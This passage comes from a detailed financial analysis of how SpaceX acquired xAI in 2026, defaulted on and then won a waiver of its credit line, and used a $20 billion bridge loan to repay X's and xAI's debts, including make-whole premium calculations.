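These probably would not have fetched $5 billion in a forced sale. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, and the AI division's depreciation and amortization more than doubled in 2025, to $3.6 billion. The power equipment belonged to Stateline, which was majority-owned by an outside company, Solaris. X had guaranteed none of the debt, and its own lenders had first claim on nearly everything it owned.

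The lenders also could not rely on xAI's later purchases as collateral. Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) reported in October that a separate company would buy the processors for xAI's next data center, Colossus 2, and rent them to xAI. Because xAI would only rent these processors, its lenders could not seize them.

### Why the lenders wanted protection against early repayment

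The lenders who charged xAI 12.5 percent could lose much of their principal if it failed, but would earn only their interest if it did very well. They might not earn that rate for long, because success would make xAI a safer borrower, and it could then borrow elsewhere at a lower rate and pay them off.

If an investor puts $100 into the notes, is repaid after a year and can reinvest only at 7.6 percent, the investor loses $4.90 of interest a year for the remaining four years, or nearly $20 in all. A prepayment premium covers part of this loss and makes the borrower less likely to repay early.

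SpaceX puts the price of repaying the notes at 106.25 percent of principal before 15 July 2027 and 103.13 percent over the next year, premiums of about six and three months' interest. The price of repaying the two loans was 103 percent before 30 June 2027 and 101 percent over the next year.

These premiums would have covered less than a third of the loss in the example, and SpaceX paid more than 117 percent for the notes, probably because of a make-whole premium like the one on the old Twitter notes. According to Particle.news' *xAI to Repay $3 Billion in High-Yield Bonds Early, Bloomberg Reports*, the notes were designed to stay outstanding for about two years, and earlier repayment typically incurs a make-whole or similar charge.

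### The price of the notes up to March 2026

The notes gained value from the start, but more than half of the gain came in the first nine weeks of 2026.

| Date | Cents per dollar of principal | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 100 | issue price |
| 30 September 2025 | about 105 | Great Elm's valuation |
| 31 December 2025 | about 106 | SpaceX's estimate |
| Just before the news of 2 March 2026 | about 114 | market price |
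| After the news | about 117 | market price |
| 5 March 2026 | 117.3 | SpaceX's repayment |

The two figures for 2025 after the issue are estimates. At the end of September, Great Elm valued notes that had cost it $898,000 at $945,000, which is about 105 cents on the dollar if it had paid about face value. By the end of December, as bdcinfo's *Great Elm Capital* (2026) shows, it had raised its valuation to $960,000, or about 107 cents.

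Using yields on recent debt issues, SpaceX estimated the fair value of all the notes at $3,173 million on that date. Its accounts carried them at $2,988 million, which was the $3 billion xAI had borrowed minus $12 million of costs not yet written off. A buyer paying the fair value would have earned a little under 11 percent a year until 2030, so investors were already accepting a lower yield on xAI's debt than in June.

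The notes then rose by about 8 cents in two months, before any public report of the repayment. xAI raised its $20 billion from shareholders in January, and SpaceX bought the company on 2 February. Both events made default less likely, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. At 114 cents on the dollar, the notes yielded about 8.6 percent to 2030, much closer to the yield on an ordinary junk bond.

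Investors who paid 114 cents on the dollar for the notes would have lost money if xAI had soon bought them back at 106.25 cents. They must have expected xAI either to leave the notes outstanding for some time or to pay a much larger premium for repaying them early.

After the news, BondbloX (2026) quoted the notes at 116.3 cents, which left little room for the price to rise because investors expected to receive 117 cents.

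### How the five debts add up to $17.5 billion

By the end of 2025 xAI had paid $5 million off each of its two loans and owed $4,990 million in all. X's B-1 and B-3 loans brought the total to $17,460 million, the "roughly $17.5 billion" that Bloomberg reported.

SpaceX's balance sheet lists the same debts at a lower figure, $17,070 million, because it subtracts $390 million of fees and discounts that SpaceX had not yet counted as an expense. The lenders were still owed the full principal.

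| Debt at 31 December 2025 | Interest rate | Repayment date | Principal ($ million) | Amount on balance sheet ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X's B-1 loan | SOFR plus 6.50% | 27 October 2029 | 6,504 | 6,224 |
| X's B-3 loan | 9.50% | 27 October 2029 | 5,966 | 5,912 |
| xAI's fixed-rate loan | 12.50% | 30 June 2030 | 995 | 991 |
| xAI's floating-rate loan | SOFR plus 7.25% | 30 June 2030 | 995 | 955 |
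| xAI's notes | 12.50% | 30 June 2030 | 3,000 | 2,988 |
| Total | | | 17,460 | 17,070 |

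## How buying xAI put SpaceX in default on a credit line

Musk announced on 2 February 2026, a month before the repayment, that SpaceX had bought xAI. Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, said the purpose was to launch data centers into space. Tech Brew's *Mergers and X-quisitions* (2026) reported that skeptics saw the deal as a financial rescue of xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) contrasted SpaceX, which had lucrative government contracts and few credible competitors, with xAI, which had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue.

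### The terms of the merger

SpaceX paid for xAI entirely in its own shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). That fraction grew to about 0.717 when SpaceX split each of its shares into five in May.

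The $250 billion price was more than twice the $113 billion at which Musk had valued xAI and X together ten months earlier. Each company had its own law firm, but Musk held most of the votes in both, so the price is no more reliable than the one xAI paid for X.

SpaceX bought xAI through a triangular merger, in which the buyer sets up a new company to merge with the target, and the target's shareholders receive shares in the buyer. The target's assets and debts stay in a separate company that the buyer owns, whereas in an ordinary merger the combined company owes everything that either company owed. Reuters' sources said SpaceX did this in two steps, using two companies set up in Nevada, and that xAI's shareholders would owe no tax on their new shares until they sold them.

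xAI thus became a wholly owned subsidiary, with X beneath it, and SpaceX did not become liable for the debts of either. The structure also helped to protect SpaceX from X's legal troubles, which included a European investigation into sexualized fake images of real women made with Grok.

xAI's noteholders gained from the merger even though SpaceX had guaranteed nothing. Their notes traded at 107 cents on the dollar before news of the deal, rose to 111 after Reuters first reported it in late January, and reached 113.5 on 4 February. Most of the rise in the notes' price in early 2026 therefore came with the merger. Investors seem to have assumed that SpaceX would not let xAI fail.

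### Why the merger did not force X and xAI to repay

In 2022, Twitter's noteholders could sell their notes back to the company because of a change-of-control clause, which lets lenders demand repayment if the borrower gets a new controlling owner.

xAI's debt appears to have had a similar clause, with an exemption for Musk. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, told Reuters that the clause did not apply to "permitted holders", a group that included xAI's principal investor and his affiliates. An affiliate usually means any company under the same person's control, which would cover SpaceX. On this reading, xAI had only moved from one of Musk's companies to another.

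People familiar with the deal instead told Reuters that its two-step structure had avoided triggering the clause. The structure alone probably wouldn't be enough, because change-of-control clauses generally depend on who ends up with the votes, whether or not the borrower survives as a separate company. Twitter survived Musk's purchase as a separate company, and its noteholders could still sell their notes back. The exemption for Musk is the better explanation.

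The evidence on X's loans is less direct. When xAI bought X in March 2025, X's lenders left their loans in place, which suggests that they had agreed to a similar exemption.

The clause might not have mattered much for xAI's notes. Such clauses in junk bonds usually let investors sell at 101 cents on the dollar, and investors would have had no reason to do that when the notes were worth 113.5 cents.

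SpaceX was already in default under one of its own loan agreements when Woodruff said he saw "no realistic possibility" that the merger would trigger a default. He was talking about xAI's debt, and he seems to have been right about that.

### The promises SpaceX broke

In February 2025, a year before the merger, a group of banks led by Bank of America gave SpaceX a $1.5 billion revolving credit line. SpaceX did not borrow from it in 2025 or early 2026. The line was unsecured, so the banks relied on SpaceX's general ability to repay and on covenants, which are promises about how a borrower will behave. Several covenants concerned SpaceX's subsidiaries.

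Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to a supermarket that owns a bakery, and both businesses fail. The supermarket's own assets sell for $60 million and the bakery's sell for $100 million. If the bakery has no debts, its $100 million goes to the supermarket as its owner, and the bank gets all its money back. If the bakery owes $90 million to its own lenders, they get paid first, so only $10 million reaches the supermarket and the bank recovers $70 million.

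The bank could protect itself by asking the bakery to guarantee the supermarket's loan. The bank could then claim against the bakery directly, on equal terms with the bakery's unsecured lenders. But if the bakery's lenders have a lien on all its assets, they still take the first $90 million and the guarantee adds nothing. A careful bank therefore asks for guarantees and also limits subsidiaries' debts and liens.

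SpaceX's banks had done all of this, and the merger broke all three promises. SpaceX's *FIRST AMENDMENT TO CREDIT AGREEMENT AND WAIVER* (2026) lists the breaches.

| What SpaceX had promised | How the merger broke the promise |
| --- | --- |
| To keep its subsidiaries' debts within set limits | X and xAI owed about $17.5 billion on the five debts alone |
| To keep liens on the group's assets within set limits | X's lenders had a lien on nearly everything X owned, and xAI's debts were also secured |
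| To have subsidiaries with large debts guarantee the credit line | The X and xAI companies that owed the money had not guaranteed it |

SpaceX had not borrowed anything new. X and xAI had simply become its subsidiaries, which made their old debts count toward the limits. The agreement makes an allowance for debts that come with an acquisition, but only up to $250 million before SpaceX lists its shares. The five debts were about 70 times that. (The published text includes changes that the banks accepted in March, so the allowance in February may have been different, but it is hard to imagine one large enough.)

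SpaceX attributes the default to the amount of debt it took on "at the subsidiary level", so the merger structure was part of the problem. Keeping the debts in subsidiaries protected SpaceX from X's and xAI's lenders, but it also left those lenders ahead of SpaceX's own banks in any claim on those companies' assets. If SpaceX had taken on the debts directly, it would not have broken the limit on subsidiary debt, although the liens would still have been a breach.

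The list of breaches is also the best evidence that X's and xAI's lenders had no right to demand repayment. SpaceX's credit agreement treats a change of control under any other large debt as a change of control at SpaceX, and the list does not include a change of control.

### What the banks could do about it

SpaceX calls the breach a "technical default", which usually means a broken promise other than a missed payment. The breach was more serious than that term suggests, because the waiver classes the excess debt and the liens as "Events of Default". These covenants had no grace period, so the banks could act at once.

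The banks' main power was to refuse to lend. While in default, SpaceX could not borrow on the credit line or use it to obtain new letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay someone if SpaceX does not. If enough of the banks agreed, they could also cancel the line. They could have demanded immediate repayment of any loans, but SpaceX had not taken any.

The banks had no lien on SpaceX's assets, so they could not seize them, and they had no say over the debts of X and xAI. Many loan agreements treat a default on one large debt as a default on others, but SpaceX had very little other borrowing of its own. The immediate damage was therefore that SpaceX lost access to $1.5 billion in credit it had not been using.

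An unresolved default would have become more awkward over time. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares and would have had to tell investors that it was in breach of its main bank agreement. New lenders also usually want a borrower to settle existing defaults before they lend.

The banks waived the default on 2 March, after 28 days, on condition that SpaceX's $20 billion bridge loan took effect at about the same time. SpaceX also gave up any legal claims it might have against the banks over the credit line and agreed to pay the lead bank's expenses.

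The banks were probably never close to punishing SpaceX. Bank of America, Citibank, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley signed the waiver, and the *BRIDGE LOAN CREDIT AGREEMENT* (2026) names all four, along with JPMorgan, as arrangers of the new loan. SpaceX was also choosing banks for its stock-market listing. Reuters reported that the company had invited some of Wall Street's top bankers to its campus in Hawthorne, California, in January and planned to choose some of the banks in February. A bank that wanted a part in the world's largest share sale had little reason to cancel a credit line that SpaceX was not using.

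#### Why a waiver was not enough

A waiver excuses past breaches, but SpaceX also had to comply with the agreement from then on. Repaying the five debts would not have brought it within the old limits, because xAI also owed billions of dollars on computing equipment. The banks therefore relaxed the agreement as well.

They allowed SpaceX's subsidiaries to borrow up to $11.75 billion to pay for AI chips, provided that the lenders generally could not pursue SpaceX for the money. They also added exceptions for data centers, radio spectrum and spaceports.

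The agreement also limited the whole group's debt to 3.75 times its EBITDA, or 4.25 times for a year after a large acquisition. SpaceX could originally subtract half of its unrestricted cash from its debt before applying this test, but the banks raised that share to 85 percent. Until the listing, SpaceX could also leave up to $19.5 billion of lease obligations out of the test.

The missing guarantees took slightly longer to arrange. The banks gave SpaceX up to ten days to have certain subsidiaries guarantee the credit line. These were probably X Corp., X.AI LLC and CTC Property, the three subsidiaries that guaranteed the bridge loan.

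### Why SpaceX repaid at once

The default explains the timing of the repayment well. The amended agreement gave SpaceX ten days to repay xAI's notes and release the liens behind them, but it allowed no extra time for the four term loans, which were far too large to fit under the remaining limits. SpaceX repaid the loans the same day and the notes three days later. Missing the deadline for the notes would have immediately put it in default again.

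The default is a less convincing explanation for why the debts were repaid at all. SpaceX owed nothing on the credit line, so it could have cancelled the line or asked the banks to let X and xAI keep their debts. Either would probably have cost much less than the more than $1 billion in penalties for early repayment. SpaceX must have had other reasons for wanting the debts repaid.

The coming listing was probably the most important reason for the repayment. Bloomberg linked the two from the start, and Octus, citing its own sources, reported that SpaceX had arranged the bridge loan to repay the debts before the listing. The contracts show that SpaceX and its banks had the listing in mind. SpaceX had to use money from a share sale to pay down the bridge loan, and the amended credit line relaxed several limits once SpaceX had listed. SpaceX filed confidentially for the sale 30 days after repaying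 the loans.

It is reasonable to infer that SpaceX wanted to make itself more attractive to people buying its shares. The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs* described the refinancing as cleaning up the balance sheet. That is only partly true, because the new debt was simpler and cheaper but, at $20 billion, larger than the $17.5 billion it replaced.

Saving interest was also a good reason to repay. SpaceX's filing shows that the interest rate on the bridge loan was less than half the rates on the old debts. But SpaceX could have saved a similar amount by refinancing a few months earlier or later, so the saving does not explain why it acted in March. A month before, analysts had told Reuters that one advantage of the merger structure was avoiding the need to refinance xAI's debt while interest rates were high. They may have underestimated how much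 more cheaply SpaceX could borrow than xAI.

Repayment also freed the assets that X and xAI had pledged, including X assets with a book value of $42 billion. The banks had required SpaceX to clear the liens behind xAI's notes. SpaceX may also have wanted the assets freed so that xAI could pledge its chips and data centers to new lenders, which the amended agreement had just allowed. This is a guess, since SpaceX does not give it as a reason.

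There is even less direct evidence that SpaceX was trying to secure an investment-grade rating, although it had a clear incentive because the interest rates on the credit line and the bridge loan depended on its rating. Rating agencies often give a parent's unsecured debt a lower rating when its subsidiaries have large secured debts, because the parent's lenders could end up like the bank in the supermarket example. SpaceX may have been trying to protect its standing with lenders as much as improve it. In 2025, its banks had based the credit line's pricing on a scale made up almost entirely of investment-grade ratings, which suggests they already saw SpaceX as that kind of borrower before it took on the debts of X and xAI.

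## The $20 billion bridge loan that repaid the lenders

SpaceX repaid the five debts with $20 billion borrowed from a group of banks. In March, the obvious guess had been that the money would come from xAI's January share sale, which also raised $20 billion, slightly more than the repayment would cost. The matching figures appear to be a coincidence.

### Why the January share sale was not the source

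xAI (2026) announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion in its "Series E" round of share sales, against a target of $15 billion. The investors included Valor Equity Partners, StepStone Group, Fidelity, Baron Capital, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The chipmaker Nvidia and the network-equipment maker Cisco also took part. Both could expect to earn some of their money back, since they sell the kind of equipment that xAI was buying.

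xAI said it would spend the money on data centers, AI products and research. Its law firm gave the same purposes in Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Advises xAI in Latest $20 Billion Equity Financing* (2026). Neither mentioned repaying debt. It would have been an awkward use of the money, because people who had just bought shares in a fast-growing AI company would have seen nearly all of it go to old lenders, most of them left over from the Twitter buyout.

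Most of the money had also arrived before xAI announced the round. SpaceX reports that xAI had 179.2 million Series E shares outstanding at the end of 2025. At $75.46 a share, the price at which SpaceX later let xAI's staff sell their shares for cash, xAI would have collected about $13.5 billion by then. The remaining $6.5 billion is consistent with SpaceX's accounts for the first quarter of 2026, when the group took in $7.4 billion more from selling shares than in the same quarter of 2025.

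Octus estimated that the combined company had roughly $24.8 billion in cash at the end of 2025, enough to repay the five debts outright. But SpaceX was spending quickly. In the first quarter, its operations brought in $1 billion, while its capital spending rose by $6 billion from a year earlier and it paid $2.4 billion to buy shares from current and former xAI staff. SpaceX ended March with $23.7 billion in cash and short-term securities, and would have had about $3.7 billion without the bridge loan.

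SpaceX names the bridge loan as the source of the repayment. Under the *BRIDGE LOAN CREDIT AGREEMENT*, it could draw the money only if it repaid the old debts at substantially the same time. This makes the repayment easier to trace than many company payments, which often can't be matched to a source because money mixes in the company's bank accounts.

### The terms of the loan

| Term | What SpaceX agreed |
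| --- | --- |
| Amount | $20 billion |
| Security | none |
| Guarantors | X Corp., X.AI LLC and CTC Property |
| Interest | SOFR plus 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points, depending on SpaceX's credit rating |
| Effective interest rate at 31 March 2026 | 4.58% |
| Repayment date | 2 September 2027, with two optional extensions of three months each |
| Penalty for early repayment | none |

Goldman Sachs led the five banks that arranged the loan. The others were Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley, which had also arranged the debts it repaid. The banks could spread the risk by bringing in more lenders during the first 60 days.

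The banks used fees to encourage SpaceX to replace the loan quickly. If SpaceX still owed the full $20 billion after a year, it would pay $25 million, then another $50 million three months later. Each extension would cost another $50 million. Keeping the whole loan until March 2028 would have cost $175 million in fees on top of the interest. These terms were less strict than those of Twitter's 2022 bridge loans, whose interest margins were meant to rise every three months.

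SpaceX also paid very little to get the loan. It had $21 million of borrowing costs left to write off at the end of March, which suggests it paid about $22 million up front, or 0.1 percent of the loan. By comparison, xAI gave up $40 million in June 2025 to borrow $1 billion at a floating rate.

#### X and xAI guarantee their owner's debt

Before March, SpaceX was not liable for X's and xAI's debt. The bridge loan made SpaceX the borrower. X Corp., which runs the social network, and two xAI companies each guaranteed the full amount.

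As in the earlier supermarket example, the guarantees gave SpaceX's banks a direct claim on these subsidiaries. The banks had no lien on the subsidiaries' assets, but X's and xAI's old lenders no longer had one either.

### How SpaceX spent the $20 billion

SpaceX could draw the loan in at most two parts, within ten days. The first had to coincide with the repayment of the four term loans, which happened on 2 March. The second was tied to xAI's notes, which SpaceX repaid on 5 March.

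| Use of the money ($ million) | 2 March | 5 March | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal | 14,460 | 3,000 | 17,460 |
| Penalties for early repayment | 646 | 518 | 1,164 |
| Total paid, before interest | 15,106 | 3,518 | 18,624 |
| Left from the $20 billion | | | 1,376 |

The table shows the principal owed at the end of 2025. These amounts should still have been correct in March, at least for X's B-1 loan, because the next quarterly installment was not due until the end of that month.

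The three guarantors joined only when SpaceX drew the second part of the loan, so for three days SpaceX alone was responsible for the money it had borrowed. The agreement gives no reason for the gap, but the most likely one is that the terms of xAI's notes restricted what xAI's companies could guarantee while the notes were outstanding.

The lenders repaid were mostly investment funds. Besides Apollo and Fidelity, the holders of X's debt included funds run by Oaktree, Silver Point and Sixth Street, according to Octus. Fidelity had also bought xAI shares in January.

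SpaceX also had to pay the interest accrued since the last payment dates. This was about $52 million on xAI's notes, which paid interest every January and July. The figure for X's loans is harder to work out because X could choose to pay monthly, quarterly or twice a year. But SpaceX's accrued interest on all its debt was only $416 million at the end of 2025 and $68 million by the end of March. After interest and fees, SpaceX probably had about $1 billion left, which it used for general corporate purposes.

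#### Did the loan reduce SpaceX's debt?

Reuters reported in April that the bridge loan had helped cut SpaceX's total debt from $22.05 billion to $20.07 billion. The drop is hard to reconcile with a $20 billion loan that replaced $17.5 billion of debt.

The two totals seem to count different things. The first matches SpaceX's debt at the end of 2025, though Reuters dated it to the end of 2024. It includes $4.5 billion for computing equipment that xAI had sold and rented back, which accounting rules treat as borrowing. The second is barely more than the bridge loan, so it must leave that equipment out. Without the equipment, SpaceX's debt was about $17.5 billion before the refinancing and $20.1 billion after it. The bridge loan therefore increased SpaceX's debt by about $2.5 billion, which paid the penalties and left some money over.

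### Why SpaceX could borrow so much more cheaply than xAI

xAI had paid 12.5 percent on most of its debt, nearly three times the 4.58 percent that SpaceX paid on the bridge loan. Part of the explanation is in how the banks set the interest rate.

| SpaceX's credit rating | Margin over SOFR (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| A or higher | 0.750 |
| A- | 0.875 |
| BBB+ | 1.000 |
| BBB | 1.125 |
| BBB- | 1.250 |
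| BB+ or lower, or no rating | 1.750 |

BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating, so only the bottom row applies to a junk-rated borrower. If SOFR was about 3.7 percent at the end of March, SpaceX was paying a margin of less than 0.9 points, which would put it in one of the top two rows. For SpaceX to have been paying the junk margin, SOFR would have had to be below 2.9 percent. SpaceX did not need a public rating to get these terms because the banks accepted private ratings, which an agency gives to a company and its lenders but does not publish.

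Even the junk margin of 1.75 points was far below the 7.25 points that xAI had paid on its floating-rate loan. The banks evidently saw SpaceX as a much safer borrower whatever its rating.

The main reason was probably SpaceX's other businesses. In 2024 its three divisions earned $5.35 billion, by SpaceX's own adjusted measure of EBITDA. Connectivity, which is mostly the satellite internet service Starlink, earned $3.85 billion, and the rocket business earned $1.15 billion. The AI division, which includes X, earned $347 million, about 6 percent of the total. X's and xAI's lenders had claims only on companies in the AI division, while SpaceX's lenders could rely on the earnings of all three.

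The banks barred SpaceX from selling Starlink, or any major part of it, to anyone outside its corporate group. Without that rule, SpaceX could have sold the business that made the loan safe and left the banks with a claim only on the rest.

SpaceX was still a riskier borrower than these earnings suggest. Its operations produced $6.8 billion of cash in 2025, about seven times what a year's interest on the bridge loan would be ($916 million). But it invested $19.6 billion that year, mainly in data centers and launch facilities, and Octus cites a report that SpaceX lost $4.94 billion. Like xAI, SpaceX depended on raising more money from investors.

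SpaceX was much better placed to do so than xAI had been. The February merger valued the combined company at more than 60 times the bridge loan, while xAI had been worth 16 times its new debt in June 2025. Even if the merger valuation was ten times too high, SpaceX would still have been worth more than six times the loan.

The gap between 4.58 and 12.5 percent also exaggerates the difference between the two borrowers, because xAI's lenders had committed their money for five years and the banks for only 18 months, or two years with the extensions. The banks expected to be repaid from a stock-market listing well before then. A fairer comparison is with the five-year notes that SpaceX sold in June 2026, which pay 5.35 percent. On that basis, being part of SpaceX lowered the annual interest rate by about 7 percentage points.

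The banks may have had another reason to lend cheaply. Octus reported that SpaceX had chosen all five as lead banks for its listing, and according to The Next Web, the company hoped to raise up to $75 billion. A fee of even 1 percent on that amount would give the banks that sold the shares $750 million to split. A margin of 0.875 points on the bridge loan is worth $175 million a year before the banks' own costs. There is no direct evidence that the banks discounted the loan to win the listing, but banks commonly lend to a company on generous terms to compete for its other business.

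### The limit on SpaceX's debt

The bridge loan had one regular financial test, which now also applied to SpaceX's credit line. At the end of every quarter, SpaceX's debt minus 85 percent of its cash could not exceed 3.75 times its EBITDA over the previous year.

SpaceX's figures for 31 March 2026 show how the test works. On that date SpaceX owed $29,132 million in principal and $1,154 million on finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accounting rules treat much like debt, for a total of $30,286 million. It had $15,852 million in cash and $7,823 million in short-term securities. Under the agreement, many such securities count as cash. If all of them qualified, SpaceX could subtract 85 percent of $23,675 million, or $20,124 million, from its debt. Its net debt would then be $10,162 million, and it would have needed EBITDA of at least $2,710 million to pass.

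The actual test was probably easier to meet, because SpaceX was allowed to leave out lease obligations until its listing. This allowance may not have covered the computing equipment that xAI had sold and rented back, because SpaceX's accounts classify that arrangement as debt, not as a lease. The result depends heavily on whether the allowance covered it.

| What counts as debt | EBITDA needed if only cash counts ($ million) | EBITDA needed if securities count too ($ million) |
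| --- | --- | --- |
| All debt and finance leases | 4,483 | 2,710 |
| All debt except finance leases and the rented-back equipment | 1,765 | 0 |

In the bottom right case, SpaceX could subtract slightly more cash than it had debt, so it would pass with any positive EBITDA. Even the strictest case requires less than the $5,350 million its divisions earned in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the agreement defines EBITDA differently and the AI division's losses grew sharply in 2025. SpaceX reported that it was in compliance at the end of March.

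The 85 percent rule meant the test limited spending more than borrowing. If SpaceX borrowed another $1 billion, its net debt rose by only $150 million if it kept the money in the bank, but by the full $1 billion if it spent the money on chips. SpaceX would eventually need another $267 million of EBITDA to support that $1 billion increase.

The test would become stricter once SpaceX listed, because the company would then have to count its leases in full. By then it would also have the money from the share sale, which would help it pass.

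### The duty to repay from the listing

The banks did not want to wait until September 2027 for repayment if SpaceX raised large sums elsewhere. If SpaceX sold bonds or took out most kinds of new loan, it had to use the net proceeds to repay the bridge loan within three business days. The main exceptions, which let SpaceX keep financing its expansion, were borrowing up to $5 billion on its credit line and loans to buy AI chips, data centers, radio spectrum or spaceports.

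If SpaceX listed on the stock market, it would have six months to repay an amount equal to the net proceeds, up to what it still owed. If it raised only $15 billion, it would have to repay $15 billion within six months and the other $5 billion by September 2027. If it raised close to $75 billion, it would have to repay the whole loan within six months. The Next Web wrote that SpaceX had to repay "at least some of the loan", which understated the requirement for a listing of the size SpaceX was planning.

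SpaceX could spend its new shareholders' money on rockets and data centers and repay the banks from another source, as long as it met the deadline. This probably made the shares easier to sell, since few investors would want to buy shares in a space company to pay off debt left over from the Twitter buyout.

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June 2026, which put the deadline in mid-December. Eleven days later, on 23 June, SpaceX announced that it had priced $25 billion of bonds. It intended to use the proceeds to repay the bridge loan in full, more than eight months before the first of the banks' extra fees would have been due.

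## What early repayment cost and what it saved

SpaceX paid $1,164 million on top of the principal to repay the five debts early. In return, it roughly halved the interest on them. At early 2026 interest rates, the saving would cover the extra cost in a little over a year. Nearly all of the benefit comes from X's loans, and SpaceX would have done slightly better to wait on xAI's notes.

### How call protection works

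A call is a borrower's right to repay a bond before its due date. Call protection is the set of terms that restrict this right or charge the borrower for using it. Loans to risky companies often have similar terms.

American junk bonds usually have a first call date, a few years after the sale, from which the borrower can repay at a call price agreed in advance. The call price typically starts at the principal plus half a year's interest and falls every year until it equals the principal. A borrower that repays before the first call date usually has to pay a make-whole premium, which gives lenders roughly what they would have received if the borrower had waited.

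The bakery's $40 million of notes pay 9 percent interest. If the first call date is exactly a year away and the call price is 104.5 percent of principal, a bakery that waits until then will pay noteholders $3.6 million of interest and $41.8 million for the notes, or $45.4 million in all. To repay them today, it has to pay the amount that would grow to $45.4 million in a year. If money earns 4 percent, that amount is $43.65 million, so the make-whole premium over the $40 million principal is $3.65 million.

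The 4 percent in this example is the discount rate. Bond contracts normally set it at the yield on US government bonds (Treasuries) plus a small spread, often half a percentage point. This is generous to lenders because it compensates them as if they could reinvest only in something almost as safe as government debt, even though they had chosen to lend to a much riskier borrower at a much higher rate.

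For notes that pay interest twice a year, the formula is:

Price = C/(1 + r/2)^n₁ + C/(1 + r/2)^n₂ + … + (C + K)/(1 + r/2)^N − A

C is each interest payment up to the first call date, K is the call price and r is the discount rate. Each exponent is the number of half-years until a payment, and N is the number of half-years until the first call date. The formula subtracts A, the interest that has built up since the last payment, because the borrower pays it separately.

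### The price of xAI's notes

SpaceX paid a premium of $518 million on xAI's notes. At the price of 106.25 percent given in SpaceX's summary, the premium would have been $187.5 million. Davis Polk describes the sale of the notes as a private placement, so xAI did not have to publish the full contract. Even without the contract, the formula for a make-whole premium can show whether such a premium explains the difference.

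The calculation below assumes a first call date of 15 July 2027, a call price of 106.25 percent on that date, and a discount rate of 3.9 percent. The interest rate and payment dates come from SpaceX's accounts.

| Payment | Date | Cents per dollar of principal | Half-years away | Value on 5 March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interest | 15 July 2026 | 6.25 | 0.72 | 6.16 |
| Interest | 15 January 2027 | 6.25 | 1.72 | 6.05 |
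| Interest | 15 July 2027 | 6.25 | 2.72 | 5.93 |
| Call price | 15 July 2027 | 106.25 | 2.72 | 100.81 |
| Minus interest built up since 15 January | | | | −1.74 |
| Make-whole price | | | | 117.21 |

At a price of 117.21, the premium on $3 billion of notes is $516 million, $2 million less than SpaceX paid. The actual premium implies a price of 117.27 and a discount rate of about 3.86 percent. If the spread over Treasuries was the usual half-point, the Treasury yield was about 3.4 percent, which is plausible given that SOFR was about 3.7 percent.

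The match also suggests that SpaceX's summary gets the call schedule wrong. Under a literal reading of the summary, the price would drop to 103.13 percent on 15 July 2027. A make-whole calculation using that price gives a premium of about $427 million, and would need a discount rate below 2 percent to reach $518 million. More likely, 106.25 percent was the price for the year starting in July 2027, and xAI had to pay the make-whole premium if it repaid before then.

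A first call date in July 2027 also fits Billionaires.Africa's (2026) report that the notes were expected to remain outstanding for at least two years. Reuters explained the premium more loosely, saying that companies repaying early typically owe a penalty plus the interest lenders expected "over the original term". xAI's notes had more than four years left. If the make-whole premium had covered all the interest up to June 2030, discounted at the same 3.9 percent, the price would have been about 134 cents on the dollar and the premium about $1 billion.

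About two-thirds of the 17-cent premium replaced interest that the lenders would have earned by July 2027, beyond what they could earn at the discount rate. The rest was the call premium they would have received on that date. Changing the discount rate by a full percentage point changes the price by only about 1.5 cents, or $45 million.

The choice of a Treasury-based rate matters more. If the contract had used 7.6 percent, the average junk-bond yield when xAI sold the notes, the price would have been about 112 cents on the dollar. SpaceX would have saved around $160 million, and lenders who put the money into ordinary junk bonds would still have been as well off as if they had waited.

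### The premiums on the other debts

X's B-1 loan was the largest of the five debts, and SpaceX could repay it without a premium. The B-3 loan had a fixed schedule of repayment prices, starting at 107.13 percent of principal before 27 October 2026. The 7.13 percent premium equals nine months' interest at 9.5 percent. On $5,966 million of principal, it comes to $425 million, the amount SpaceX reports.

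xAI's two term loans are harder to explain. At the 103 percent price that SpaceX lists for them until 30 June 2027, the premium on $1,990 million would have been $60 million. SpaceX paid $221 million, so these loans must also have had some kind of make-whole premium.

Assuming a SOFR of 3.7 percent and a discount rate of 3.9 percent, the make-whole formula gives about $257 million if the price at the end of June 2027 was 103 percent, and about $219 million if it had already dropped to 101 percent. The lower price fits well, but it requires taking SpaceX's dates literally for the loans, and the same reading fails for the notes. The loans could also have used a different formula, so this reconstruction is much weaker than the one for the notes.

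| Debt | Principal ($ million) | Premium ($ million) | Premium as a share of principal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X's B-1 loan | 6,504 | 0 | 0% |
| X's B-3 loan | 5,966 | 425 | 7.1% |
| xAI's two term loans | 1,990 | 221 | 11.1% |
| xAI's notes | 3,000 | 518 | 17.3% |
| Total | 17,460 | 1,164 | 6.7% |

xAI owed less than a third of the principal but accounted for almost two-thirds of the premiums. Its debt was less than a year old and carried the highest interest rates, so its lenders had the most to lose from early repayment.

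SpaceX puts the total repayment at $18,905 million, including interest owed up to the day it paid. Subtracting the principal and the premiums leaves about $280 million of interest. X and xAI would have owed that interest anyway, so it was not a cost of repaying early.

### Why the accounting loss was larger than the premiums

SpaceX recorded a loss of $1,526 million on the repayment, about $362 million more than the premiums. The difference comes from fees and discounts that X and xAI accepted when they borrowed.

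Suppose the bakery borrows $60 million for six years and pays its bank a $3 million fee. Accounting rules spread the fee over the life of the loan, so the bakery records an expense of about $500,000 a year. If it repays the loan after two years, it has to record the remaining $2 million as an expense at once. That expense requires no new payment, because the bakery paid the fee when it took out the loan.

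The B-1 loan accounted for $280 million of the $390 million of such costs that remained at the end of 2025. SpaceX could repay that loan without a premium, but the loan's remaining costs from the Twitter buyout still made up a large part of the accounting loss.

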